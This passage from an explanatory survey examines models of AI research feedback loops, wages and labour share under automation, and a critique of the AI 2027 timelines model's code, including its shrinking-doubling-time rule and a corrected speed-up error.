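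In this model, capability rises with both algorithms and the computing power used for training. Threefold algorithmic progress adds about 7 ECI points a year. Training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds another 9 to 10. The total of 16 to 18 is fairly close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures. Tenfold algorithmic progress would add 15 points alone, more than the whole measured rise. The figures of tenfold and 6.5 can therefore both be right only if training computing power has stopped growing.

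Suppose instead that training computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, and we lower the 6.5 until the model reproduces 14 points a year. With tenfold progress, the response of capability to algorithms is then 3.7 and the threshold is 13%. With threefold progress, the response is 5.4 and the threshold is 19%. Both thresholds are above 9%, so the conclusion no longer changes. It would change only if training computing power had grown by less than about 25% a year, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training computing power since 2024 are scarce.

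The 9% also needs checking against Cunningham and colleagues' second way of estimating the same quantity, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. That number compares the value of better AI researchers with the value of more of them. This method gives 9% only if companies spend between 29% and 58% of their research budgets on running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. At a share of 10%, each ECI point would add only 1.5% to 3%.

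Part of the gap arises because the fourfold gain measures only how much faster people do their own work, and research also needs experiments. If human work accounts for a third of research inputs, as one cited estimate suggests, a fourfold gain in that work raises total research effort only 1.6-fold. That is 3% per point, which agrees with the top of the second estimate. On these figures, the loop's strength is considerably below 0.56.

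These are all averages over 16 points, however, and the latest points may have contributed more than the early ones. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, each of those points raised productivity by about 19%, enough to pass the threshold before any adjustment for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also think the response is rising.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

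Automated AI research can keep speeding itself up only if AI is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Programs can test their own work quickly when they optimise a well-defined measure, but feedback in many other jobs is slow or ambiguous. AI research could therefore accelerate while the economy hardly changes.

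Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly amount of algorithmic progress by 1.2%, counting every path in the loop. Because 1.2 is above one, algorithmic progress accelerates. But if each 1% gain also makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below one, so their growth rate falls even as algorithmic progress speeds up. This could happen if there is too little data to keep improving broad capabilities.

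Narrow progress can also stall by itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. If both steps initially use the same amount of compute, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that step can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient as it was at the start. They call this a growth spurt, and an observer who saw only its early part could mistake it for self-sustaining acceleration.

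A forecast that feeds accelerating AI research into one of the growth models from the last section must therefore also assume how much of the gain reaches ordinary work. Without that assumption, "AI capability" means different things in the research model and the growth model.

### A network of research sectors

Software is only one of the technologies that AI depends on. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one can speed up progress in others. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning it accelerates towards a singularity, if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

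The test uses a table of elasticities that measure each sector's effect on itself and on every other sector. The table's dominant eigenvalue combines all the feedback loops into a single number, and growth accelerates if that number exceeds one.

For example, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises yearly software progress by 0.8%, and that the same holds for chip design. Neither can accelerate alone. If a 1% improvement in each also raises the other's yearly progress by 0.3%, the eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and both accelerate. If software helps chip design but chip design does not help software, the eigenvalue stays at 0.8, because there is no feedback loop between them.

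The same mathematics applies to companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single company's research is, provided that enough of each company's improvements reach the others. A measurement at Anthropic alone could then understate the loop's strength.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. But Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is currently too weak for AI research to keep speeding itself up, even though the two papers share an author, Basil Halperin, and the second builds on the first's theory.

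The papers address different questions. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, while the 9% estimate describes AI that helps human researchers. The simulation also includes other sectors and the reinvestment of output. The calibration covers only the loop through algorithms and holds computing power fixed. Cunningham and colleagues left out the economic loops mainly for simplicity, and because they expect those loops to be slower.

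Their paper does include a condition with economic loops, which requires the strengths of the separate loops to add up to more than one. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.56, the loops through investment in computing power and data must contribute more than 0.44. Both papers can therefore be right. A forecaster would contradict them only by counting the six years from today, because neither the full automation of software research nor the 5% elsewhere has been shown to exist.

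### Acceleration without full automation

Davidson and colleagues also find that a singularity can still happen even if AI can't yet do some tasks, as long as automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli works out how fast it must advance when better software is the only source of acceleration.

Simple models of research add up all the researchers, human or artificial. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, research consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace each other. AI progress raises both capability, the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

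Automated AI research must improve both efficiency and capability to keep speeding itself up. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks and soon gains nothing. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability here means the most research the company could do if AI work were unlimited and only the human tasks held it back. Both returns must exceed one for the acceleration to continue.

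In this model, the human share of research shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so full automation is unnecessary, as well as insufficient, for AI research to keep speeding itself up. The ceiling set by the human tasks follows the same formula as the weak links in the last section, but Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.61. At that value, automating 90% of tasks raises the ceiling about 370-fold, compared with 27-fold at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

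Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's time horizons and the efficiency return from published estimates of algorithmic progress.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When he draws the inputs at random from their ranges, 49% of the draws produce a self-sustaining acceleration. The share is zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. The threshold of Cunningham and colleagues was also either 7% or 18% depending on this rate, so better data on efficiency progress would sharpen both forecasts.

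The 49% covers uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about the model itself. Tadepalli leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, and he assumes each elasticity stays the same at every level of technology.

### Ideas get harder to find

The oldest objection to a self-sustaining acceleration is that research gets harder as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found this pattern in fields including computer chips, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up a constant rate of progress took more and more researchers. AI research has already used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's example is removing duplicate text from training data, which a company can do only once.

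Every model in this section already includes this effect, as the β in Jones's equation, so the objection can't refute the models by itself. The dispute is about how large the effect is. The economy-wide return of about one third is well below the threshold, while the higher estimates for software come from a few narrow areas. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says it is unclear whether AI research is already slowing because of this effect or whether partial automation will first raise research productivity dramatically.

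Chan and colleagues reply that automation would also change the supply of researchers. Even at today's pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold in months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. This is a good reason not to expect progress to be as slow as in older industries. But the historical data come from research workforces that grew far more slowly, so we can't tell from them how well so many researchers added so quickly would work together.

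### Computing power for experiments

More AI researchers would also need more computing power to run their experiments. OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that possible constraints came up in 16 interviews, with computing power mentioned in 11 and data in 5. Some interviewees thought engineers could overcome the limits on computing power, while others saw physical barriers.

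Whether experiments limit the feedback loop depends on how easily research labour can replace them. If the two have equal weight, as the tasks did in the last section's formula, increasing labour alone 100-fold raises research effort 30-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 2, but only twofold when it is 0.5.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Computing power is a weaker constraint if small experiments remain informative. Researchers can already extrapolate some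 results from very small models, and AI might improve their methods.

Training can impose a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a company has enough computing power to use them, so with fixed computing power, capability would eventually stop rising however good the algorithms became. They cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large models more than small ones. But companies had little reason to look for algorithms suited to small training runs while their computing power was growing so fast. A company with fixed computing power might look for such algorithms and find them.

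### Too many researchers at once

A larger research workforce helps only if its members can work at the same time without repeating each other. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard models allow for duplicated effort but wrongly assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. In his example, a robot factory that hires a huge number of engineers won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find, build and test improvements, often in several rounds.

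Trammell adds a new quantity, parallelisation technology, which covers everything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. He distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The standard result holds.
2. It improves more slowly than research effort, but faster than the technological frontier. An explosion still occurs, but later.
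3. It improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

In Jones's equation, the growth rate of AI efficiency, A, depends on how the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises with A. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and A tripling each year at the start, the growth rate rises in proportion to A^0.5 if the number of researchers rises in proportion to A, and to A^0.25 if that number rises in proportion to A^0.75. If the number rises in proportion to A^0.5, the growth rate stays constant and A keeps tripling each year.

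| Useful researchers rise with | Months to a thousandfold rise in A | Months until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| A (case 1) | 21 | 22 |
| A^0.75 (case 2) | 36 | 44 |
| A^0.5 (case 3) | 75 | Never |

Even in the third case, A rises a thousandfold in a little over six years. Like a minimum generation time, the limit on parallel work prevents the singularity but still allows very fast progress.

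AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately, so the move from human to AI research could bring a large one-time gain. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for instance by getting better at choosing which experiments to run ("research taste" in the AI Futures Model). But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

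No one has measured how fast parallelisation technology improves. A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues gives some evidence on how research responds to more AI work. In it, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and the experiment does not show whether it levelled off because the agents repeated each other's work or because only hard improvements were left. Trammell proposes separating these explanations by giving teams of different sizes the same problem for the same length of time.

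### Can the elasticities stay constant?

All of these calculations use present or recent elasticities. The response of capability to computing power is the most likely to be constant, because the ECI has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power over many orders of magnitude. Its response to algorithms would also be constant if algorithms and computing power were interchangeable, but evidence that new algorithms help large models more than small ones casts doubt on that.

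The response of research effort to AI is much less likely to stay constant. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that when research tasks cannot easily replace each other, the response equals the share of the research budget spent on machines. It rises as AI takes over more tasks, but falls as AI gets better at the tasks it already does. The earlier example with labour and experiments shows the size of the fall:

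| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in research effort from 1% more AI labour, at the start | With 10 times as much AI labour | With 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.76% | 0.91% |

All three rows start at the same value, so even a perfect measurement today could not show which one is correct. A forecaster who assumes a constant response has in effect chosen the middle row.

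The return to research may fall as well. Forethought expects it to drop below one eventually, as AI approaches physical limits, so any acceleration would be one part of an S-curve. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and the loop amplifies improvements while this ratio is above one. In his illustrative case, the difficulty of research grows without bound as AI approaches the limit of current methods. If the feedback is constant and the ratio starts at two, it falls to one halfway to that limit, ending the amplification. A new method could then raise the limit and restart the amplification.

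In Burtsev's basic model, the general speed of research does not affect this ratio, so adding researchers or computing power makes progress faster without making the loop self-amplifying. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop is self-amplifying, unless one also knows how much Anthropic's research inputs grew that year.

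The further ahead a forecast goes, the less it can rely on constant elasticities. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the return to research stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. With s = 0.39, the value in Li and colleagues' example, algorithms would by then be about 370 times as efficient as at the start. This gain is of the same order as the 700-fold gain measured since 2019, so the forecast makes the strong but not absurd assumption that the return holds for roughly as much further progress as researchers have already observed. The same equation gives infinite efficiency about two months later, but only if the return stays constant through unlimited further progress.

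## What work do the models leave for people?

The models of AI research in the last section leave out wages. Growth models include them, and depending on the model, people complement the machines, do the last tasks that machines can't, or do work that growth no longer requires. Wages rise in some of these models and collapse in others, even when output grows equally fast.

### Output, the labour share and wages

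The average wage depends on how much each worker produces and how much of that goes to workers:

wage = labour share × output per worker

In every model, the average wage by definition equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If the labour share falls from 60% to 6%, a tenfold rise in output per worker leaves wages unchanged, and a fivefold rise halves them. The effect on wages therefore depends on how quickly the share falls. If output per worker grows by 30% a year and the fall takes five years, wages end up 63% lower. If it takes twenty years, they end up at 19 times their starting level.

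In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than without AI but the labour share is 45% instead of 60%, so workers' total pay is almost the same as it would be without AI.

### Bottlenecks and income

In a competitive market, firms pay for each unit of an input what one more unit would add to output. The input's share of income then equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input. If 1% more workers would raise output by 0.6%, workers receive 60% of income.

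In the earlier example with two equally weighted tasks, AI made one task 100 times as productive. Suppose machines do that task and people do the other. People's share of income is then

1/(1 + 100^((σ−1)/σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the tasks. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and people receive 1/1.01, or 99%. With σ = 2 the exponent is ½, and they receive 1/11, or 9%. Before the improvement they received half.

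| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | People's share of income | People's pay compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 3.9-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 9% | 5.5-fold |
| Perfect substitutes | 1% | Unchanged |

People can receive a smaller share of income and still be paid more. With σ = 0.5 they receive nearly all income, but output only doubles. With σ = 2 they receive a small share of a much larger total and are better off.

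In a competitive model, people cannot remain the bottleneck at a date when the labour share has collapsed. If people are the bottleneck, 1% more of them raises output by nearly 1%, so they receive nearly all the income. If they receive only 6% of income, 1% more people would raise output by only 0.06%, so something else must be limiting it. For example, the 27-fold rise in output that weak links allow when machines do 90% of tasks is calculated by assuming that only the human tasks limit output. A forecaster who uses that figure cannot also assume that most income goes to the owners of machines.

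A forecaster can avoid this conflict by dropping the assumption of competition. Employers with enough market power can pay workers less than they add to output, although in the example with σ = 0.5 employers would have to keep about 94% of what workers add to bring the labour share down to 6%. The two claims can also apply to different dates, if people are the bottleneck until AI takes over their remaining tasks. Or the bottleneck may be machines, land or energy, in which case most income goes to their owners.

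### How closely machines replace people

For Trammell and Korinek, wages depend first on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or only very good ones. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people, σ, is above one, and neither the number of workers nor their own productivity changes, wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output in the long run. If output grows by 30% a year, wages grow by about 15% with σ = 2 but only 1.5% with σ = 20. With perfect substitutes, they don't grow at all. The labour share falls towards zero in all three cases.

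Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots with immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once investors have supplied enough capital for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, though those whose occupations are most similar to the newcomers' may lose.

Wages can also fall if investors put their money into robots instead of the equipment people work with. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, where a third of the income from human work goes to the owners of equipment, wages rise only if human productivity grows more than half as fast as the efficiency of robots.

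A fixed resource such as land makes workers worse off. If land receives 5% of income and technological progress improves only the machines, wages rise only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and people, is below 20. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall towards zero. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' current share of income below 5%, so in their model land would hold wages down only if machines were very close substitutes for people.

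In one case, growth is rapid and the labour share stays constant. Machines build more machines without human help, but people and machines make consumer goods together, with an elasticity of substitution between them of exactly one. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on that exact value.

### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task people can. In its model, machines take over tasks in order of complexity, and one unit of capital does as much work on an automated task as one worker.

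Doing the last tasks that machines can't is not enough to keep wages high. If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, labour is scarcer than capital only if

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker. When machines can do 90% of tasks, this requires more than 9 units of capital per worker, and at 99% it requires more than 99. With less capital than that, some people have to work on automated tasks alongside the machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns. The elasticity of substitution does not appear in the condition, so even tasks that cannot easily replace each other do not protect wages.

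Wages therefore depend on a race. Automation raises the amount of capital needed to keep labour scarce, and investment supplies it. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, including σ = 0.5, capital can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. If a is the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks each year, their equations give three outcomes:

| Speed of automation (a) | Long-run wage growth | Long-run labour share |
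|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% a year | 2 × a | Positive below 9% |
| 9% to 18% a year | 2 × (18% − a) | Zero |
| Above 18% a year | None, after a fall to what a machine earns | Zero |

At 1% a year, wages and output both grow by about 2%, much as they have over the past century.

The middle row corrects an inconsistency in the March 2024 version of the paper, where Korinek and Suh write that the labour share in this range converges to one. If a is 12%, wages grow by 12% a year while output grows by 18%, so with a constant number of workers the labour share must shrink by about 6% a year, towards zero. Their formula for the first row also reaches zero at the 9% boundary. Their wage growth rates are correct, so replacing "one" with "zero" fixes the result.

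Korinek and Suh also simulate scenarios, starting from a labour share of 66%. If machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. Output growth settles at 18% a year in both cases. The parameter values imply a wage of 1.40 units of output at the start and 0.50 after the collapse, a fall of nearly two-thirds.

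In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail that only people can do. Wages collapse because, for several years, there are too many workers for those remaining tasks. They start to recover around year 9, when investment has caught up.

Trammell and Korinek point out that two production functions can fit past data equally well but imply different wages after full automation. With σ = 0.5, doubling one constant and adjusting another leaves the fit unchanged but quadruples the final wage. That would turn the simulated wage cut of nearly two-thirds into a rise of about 40%.

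### A ceiling set by computing power

The conclusion of *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) depends on the assumption that computing power keeps growing without limit and can eventually do any kind of work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and hospitality is probably supplementary. In the model, AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

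Once computing power can do a person's work, nobody will pay the person more than the computing power would cost. This ceiling also applies to work that AI never takes over, because firms would automate that work if wages rose above the ceiling. Output grows with the stock of computing power while wages stay under the ceiling, so labour's share of income falls to zero.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how long this might take. He puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's computing capacity at 10^21. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, the labour share of 8 billion people must be below 6% once capacity passes about 10^27 to 10^29. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the stock of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, capacity would reach this range in 17 to 22 years. The calculation assumes that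 AI has taken over the bottleneck work by then.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, which seems to contradict the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh. He argues that a group of workers could always withdraw and produce in the old way. Because they cannot gain by doing so in a competitive economy, they must already earn at least as much as they did before AGI.

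The results are compatible because the models start from different economies. Restrepo's workers start with no machines, while Korinek and Suh's start with 4.6 units of capital each. Without capital, a worker in Korinek and Suh's model would earn 0.50, exactly the level wages collapse to. People never earn less than they would in a world without machines, but they lose the extra income they earned when labour was scarce and capital was plentiful. They could not restore it by withdrawing from the automated economy, because renting a machine would now cost about three times as much as at the start. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if production needs other scarce inputs.

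### What AI could do and what people hand over to it

In Restrepo's model, AGI makes it possible to automate all work, but firms automate only where it is worth the computing power. If computing power is the constraint, total wages rise continuously during the transition, although workers in particular jobs may be worse off for a time. If algorithms are the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and the wage for a skill drops suddenly when AI can do the last task that requires that skill.

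Fortune (2026) described Restrepo's paper as arguing that AGI won't automate most human work because that work isn't important enough, but Restrepo calls this an "intriguing possibility". People who keep such work would still face the ceiling on pay.

Society may also choose to reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough such jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing, but they would also limit output. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values and no other technological progress, reserving 5% of tasks for people would keep output below about 94 times its starting level, however many machines society built. An economy growing by 18% a year would reach that limit in about 25 years.

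A forecaster therefore can't combine the growth rate from a model of full automation with the jobs from a model in which people keep essential tasks. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, avoid this mistake. They expect growth to rise towards 20–30% a year once machines can do all essential work, but only if people adopt that automation. Keeping slow human decisions would severely limit growth, but they expect competition to push firms to remove those decisions. After that, people find work only where they are cheaper than machines. Their forecast is consistent, though it depends on competition overcoming any wish to keep people in charge.

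### Forecasts of growth and work

Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation also passes the check. It assumes that AI workers can replace people perfectly, so people are not a bottleneck, and a person and an AI worker earn the same once AI workers are in use. That wage equals the cost of an AI worker multiplied by the yearly output per dollar invested. It is $22,500 at the estimated cost and about $45,000 if AI workers cost ten times as much. The lower cost thus makes growth five times as fast and halves wages.

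The survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, is harder to check. They asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. In that scenario, the economists forecast that in 2050 GDP would grow 3.5% a year and 55% of adults would be working or looking for work, down from about 62% today. The 10th to 90th percentile range for that share was 45.5% to 61%, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

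Such capable AI is consistent with so many people working, because Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use. But their headline forecasts leave out wages and the labour share, so they don't show whether people would share in the growth.

The identity shows how much this leaves open. Growth of 3.5% a year for 25 years raises output 2.4-fold. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the economists expected unemployment to rise from 4% to 6%, which means that the share of adults with jobs would fall from 60% to 52%. If the adult population stayed constant, output per worker would rise 2.7-fold. The average wage would also rise 2.7-fold if the labour share stayed at 60%, but would not rise if the share fell to 22%. The economists also expected the richest 10% of households to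 increase their share of wealth from 71% to 80%, which suggests that income would shift towards capital, but not by how much.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, as Karger and colleagues note. In the models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo, wages adjust until everyone has work, so automation can lower pay but cannot cause unemployment. Forecasts of mass unemployment therefore need an assumption that these models lack. A forecaster who also predicts a collapse in wages must explain why lower wages would not keep people in work. Possible reasons include minimum wages and the time it takes to change occupation.

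## What did checking the AI 2027 timelines model reveal?

Most of the checks so far have used published equations and tables, but for AI 2027, a critic also examined the code. AI 2027 is an influential scenario from April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It describes month by month how AI takes over a leading company's coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. One of its supplements, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), models when AI will automate coding.

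### The target and the two methods

The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not choosing which experiments to run.

The first method extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes, the length of tasks it completed 80% of the time, and assumes that this horizon initially doubles in 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's doubling times of 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. Each forecaster then chooses the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate is six weeks of work and Lifland's is ten years. The method adds about four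 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than the public does.

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best human score, and then how long it will take to master longer tasks, larger codebases, work without feedback and several other things. Lifland's central estimates are 18 months for longer tasks and 24.5 months for everything else.

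Both methods also assume that AI speeds up research on the way. The program draws each input at random from a range, repeats the calculation many times and reports the median date.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, and Jurkovic both used the second method, but FutureSearch's median was five years later, so the result depends heavily on the inputs. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters then added about a year to their median, mainly to account for possible government intervention, geopolitical trouble and setbacks at AI companies.

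### Each doubling takes 10% less time

In the first method, Lifland gives a 45% chance that doubling times stay constant, a 45% chance that they shrink and a 10% chance that they grow. Jurkovic's figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. If doubling times shrink, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Calling the first doubling time T₀, the time for n doublings is

T₀ + 0.9T₀ + 0.81T₀ + … + 0.9^(n−1)·T₀ = T₀(1 − 0.9^n)/0.1

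As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10 × T₀. With T₀ = 4.5 months, any number of doublings takes less than 45 months. If the doublings start in March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

The rule is equivalent to a power law of the kind that always produces a finite-time singularity. After t months, the time horizon is

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

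Beyond 45 months, the formula raises a negative number to a fractional power and gives a complex number. The formula doesn't have to hold until the singularity, because the program switches to other calculations once the horizon reaches the required level, but the singularity still affects the dates before it.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the starting horizon barely affects this case. A Reddit user had replaced the 15 minutes in the code with 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The table gives the times calculated from the formula, without any speed-up from AI research.

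| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Months, if each takes 10% less time | Months, if each takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | About six weeks of work | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| 15 minutes | Ten years of work | 16.3 | 37 | 73 |
| 15 nanoseconds | About six weeks of work | 45.8 | 45 | 206 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Ten years of work | 52.1 | 45 | 234 |

In the AI 2027 timelines model, starting with a time horizon (the length of task an AI can complete) 60 billion times shorter delays the forecast date by only 15 months if each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic's estimates of the required horizon differ about 80-fold, but this changes the date by less than eight months under the same assumption, compared with 28 months if doubling times stay constant.

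The test of the rule is somewhat unfair, because it keeps the first doubling time at 4.5 months whatever the starting horizon. On the original curve, earlier doublings took longer, and the horizon would have been 15 nanoseconds about 160 years before March 2025. In a clarification to his forecast with Jurkovic, Lifland similarly says that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that doubling times are already shrinking.

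The test also looks less damaging when applied to the whole method. In the Reddit user's run, the median moved to 2035, compared with 2027 in the published forecast, because the cases with constant or growing doubling times are very sensitive to the starting horizon.

Even so, the test shows that if doubling times shrink, the latest possible date depends only on the first doubling time and the percentage by which each one shrinks. For the same first doubling time, the limit is 90 months if each doubling time is 5% shorter than the last, and 30 months if each is 15% shorter. The April program varied the first doubling time but always used 10% for the shrinkage, with little explanation. Lifland added uncertainty about this percentage in May 2025, which moved the median by only one month, though the range around a median can widen without moving it.

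### A backcast that exposed an error

The second part of the model that titotal tested is the speed-up from AI research. With Jurkovic's central values, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 5.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. In between, the code used

v = 1.1 × (5.5/1.1)^x

where v is the speed of algorithmic progress and x is the fraction of the way to the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of AI progress to computing power, which AI does not speed up in the model, so the overall speed is the average of v and 1.

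When titotal ran this formula backwards to 2022, the overall speed fell to about 0.6. He concluded that, under the model, current progress is 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

Dividing titotal's rounded figures, 1.1 by 0.6, gives an increase of 83% instead of 66%, probably because 1.1 is the speed of algorithmic progress alone. The overall speed today is 1.05, which is about 66% higher than 0.63, and 0.63 rounds to 0.6.

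Both percentages understate the conflict, because Jurkovic's estimate covers only algorithmic progress. If the overall speed was 0.63 in 2022, v was 0.26, so algorithmic progress in the model becomes about four times as fast in three years.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that explains the cause. They had meant to apply the exponential formula only to the gain from AI, which is v − 1, but the code applied it to the whole speed. With Jurkovic's values, the intended formula is

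v = 1 + 0.1 × 45^x

Running this version backwards makes the gain from AI disappear, so v is almost exactly 1 in 2022. Algorithmic progress today is then about 10% faster, which is well within Jurkovic's range, so the correction resolves the conflict in the backcast. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error made the median date about nine months too early.

The speed-up also applies in the "exponential" case, where each doubling takes the same number of months of research at the 2024 pace. As AI makes research faster, each doubling takes fewer calendar months, so this case is super-exponential too. The table shows how long ten doublings take with Jurkovic's central values, assuming the superhuman coder arrives at the tenth.

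| Doubling times before the speed-up | No speed-up | Speed-up as coded | Speed-up as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 45 months | 27 months | 32 months |
| 10% shorter each time | 29 months | 17 months | 21 months |

A model can include both effects without double counting, because longer tasks could become easier to master for reasons unrelated to faster research. But if AI's help to researchers caused part of the recent fall in doubling times, a forecaster who cites that fall as evidence for the 10% rule and then adds the research speed-up counts that help twice.

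### A fit the code did not use

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to the best RE-Bench scores, assuming that scores would level off at about 2.0. The curve reached 1.5, their estimate of the best human score, in 2026.

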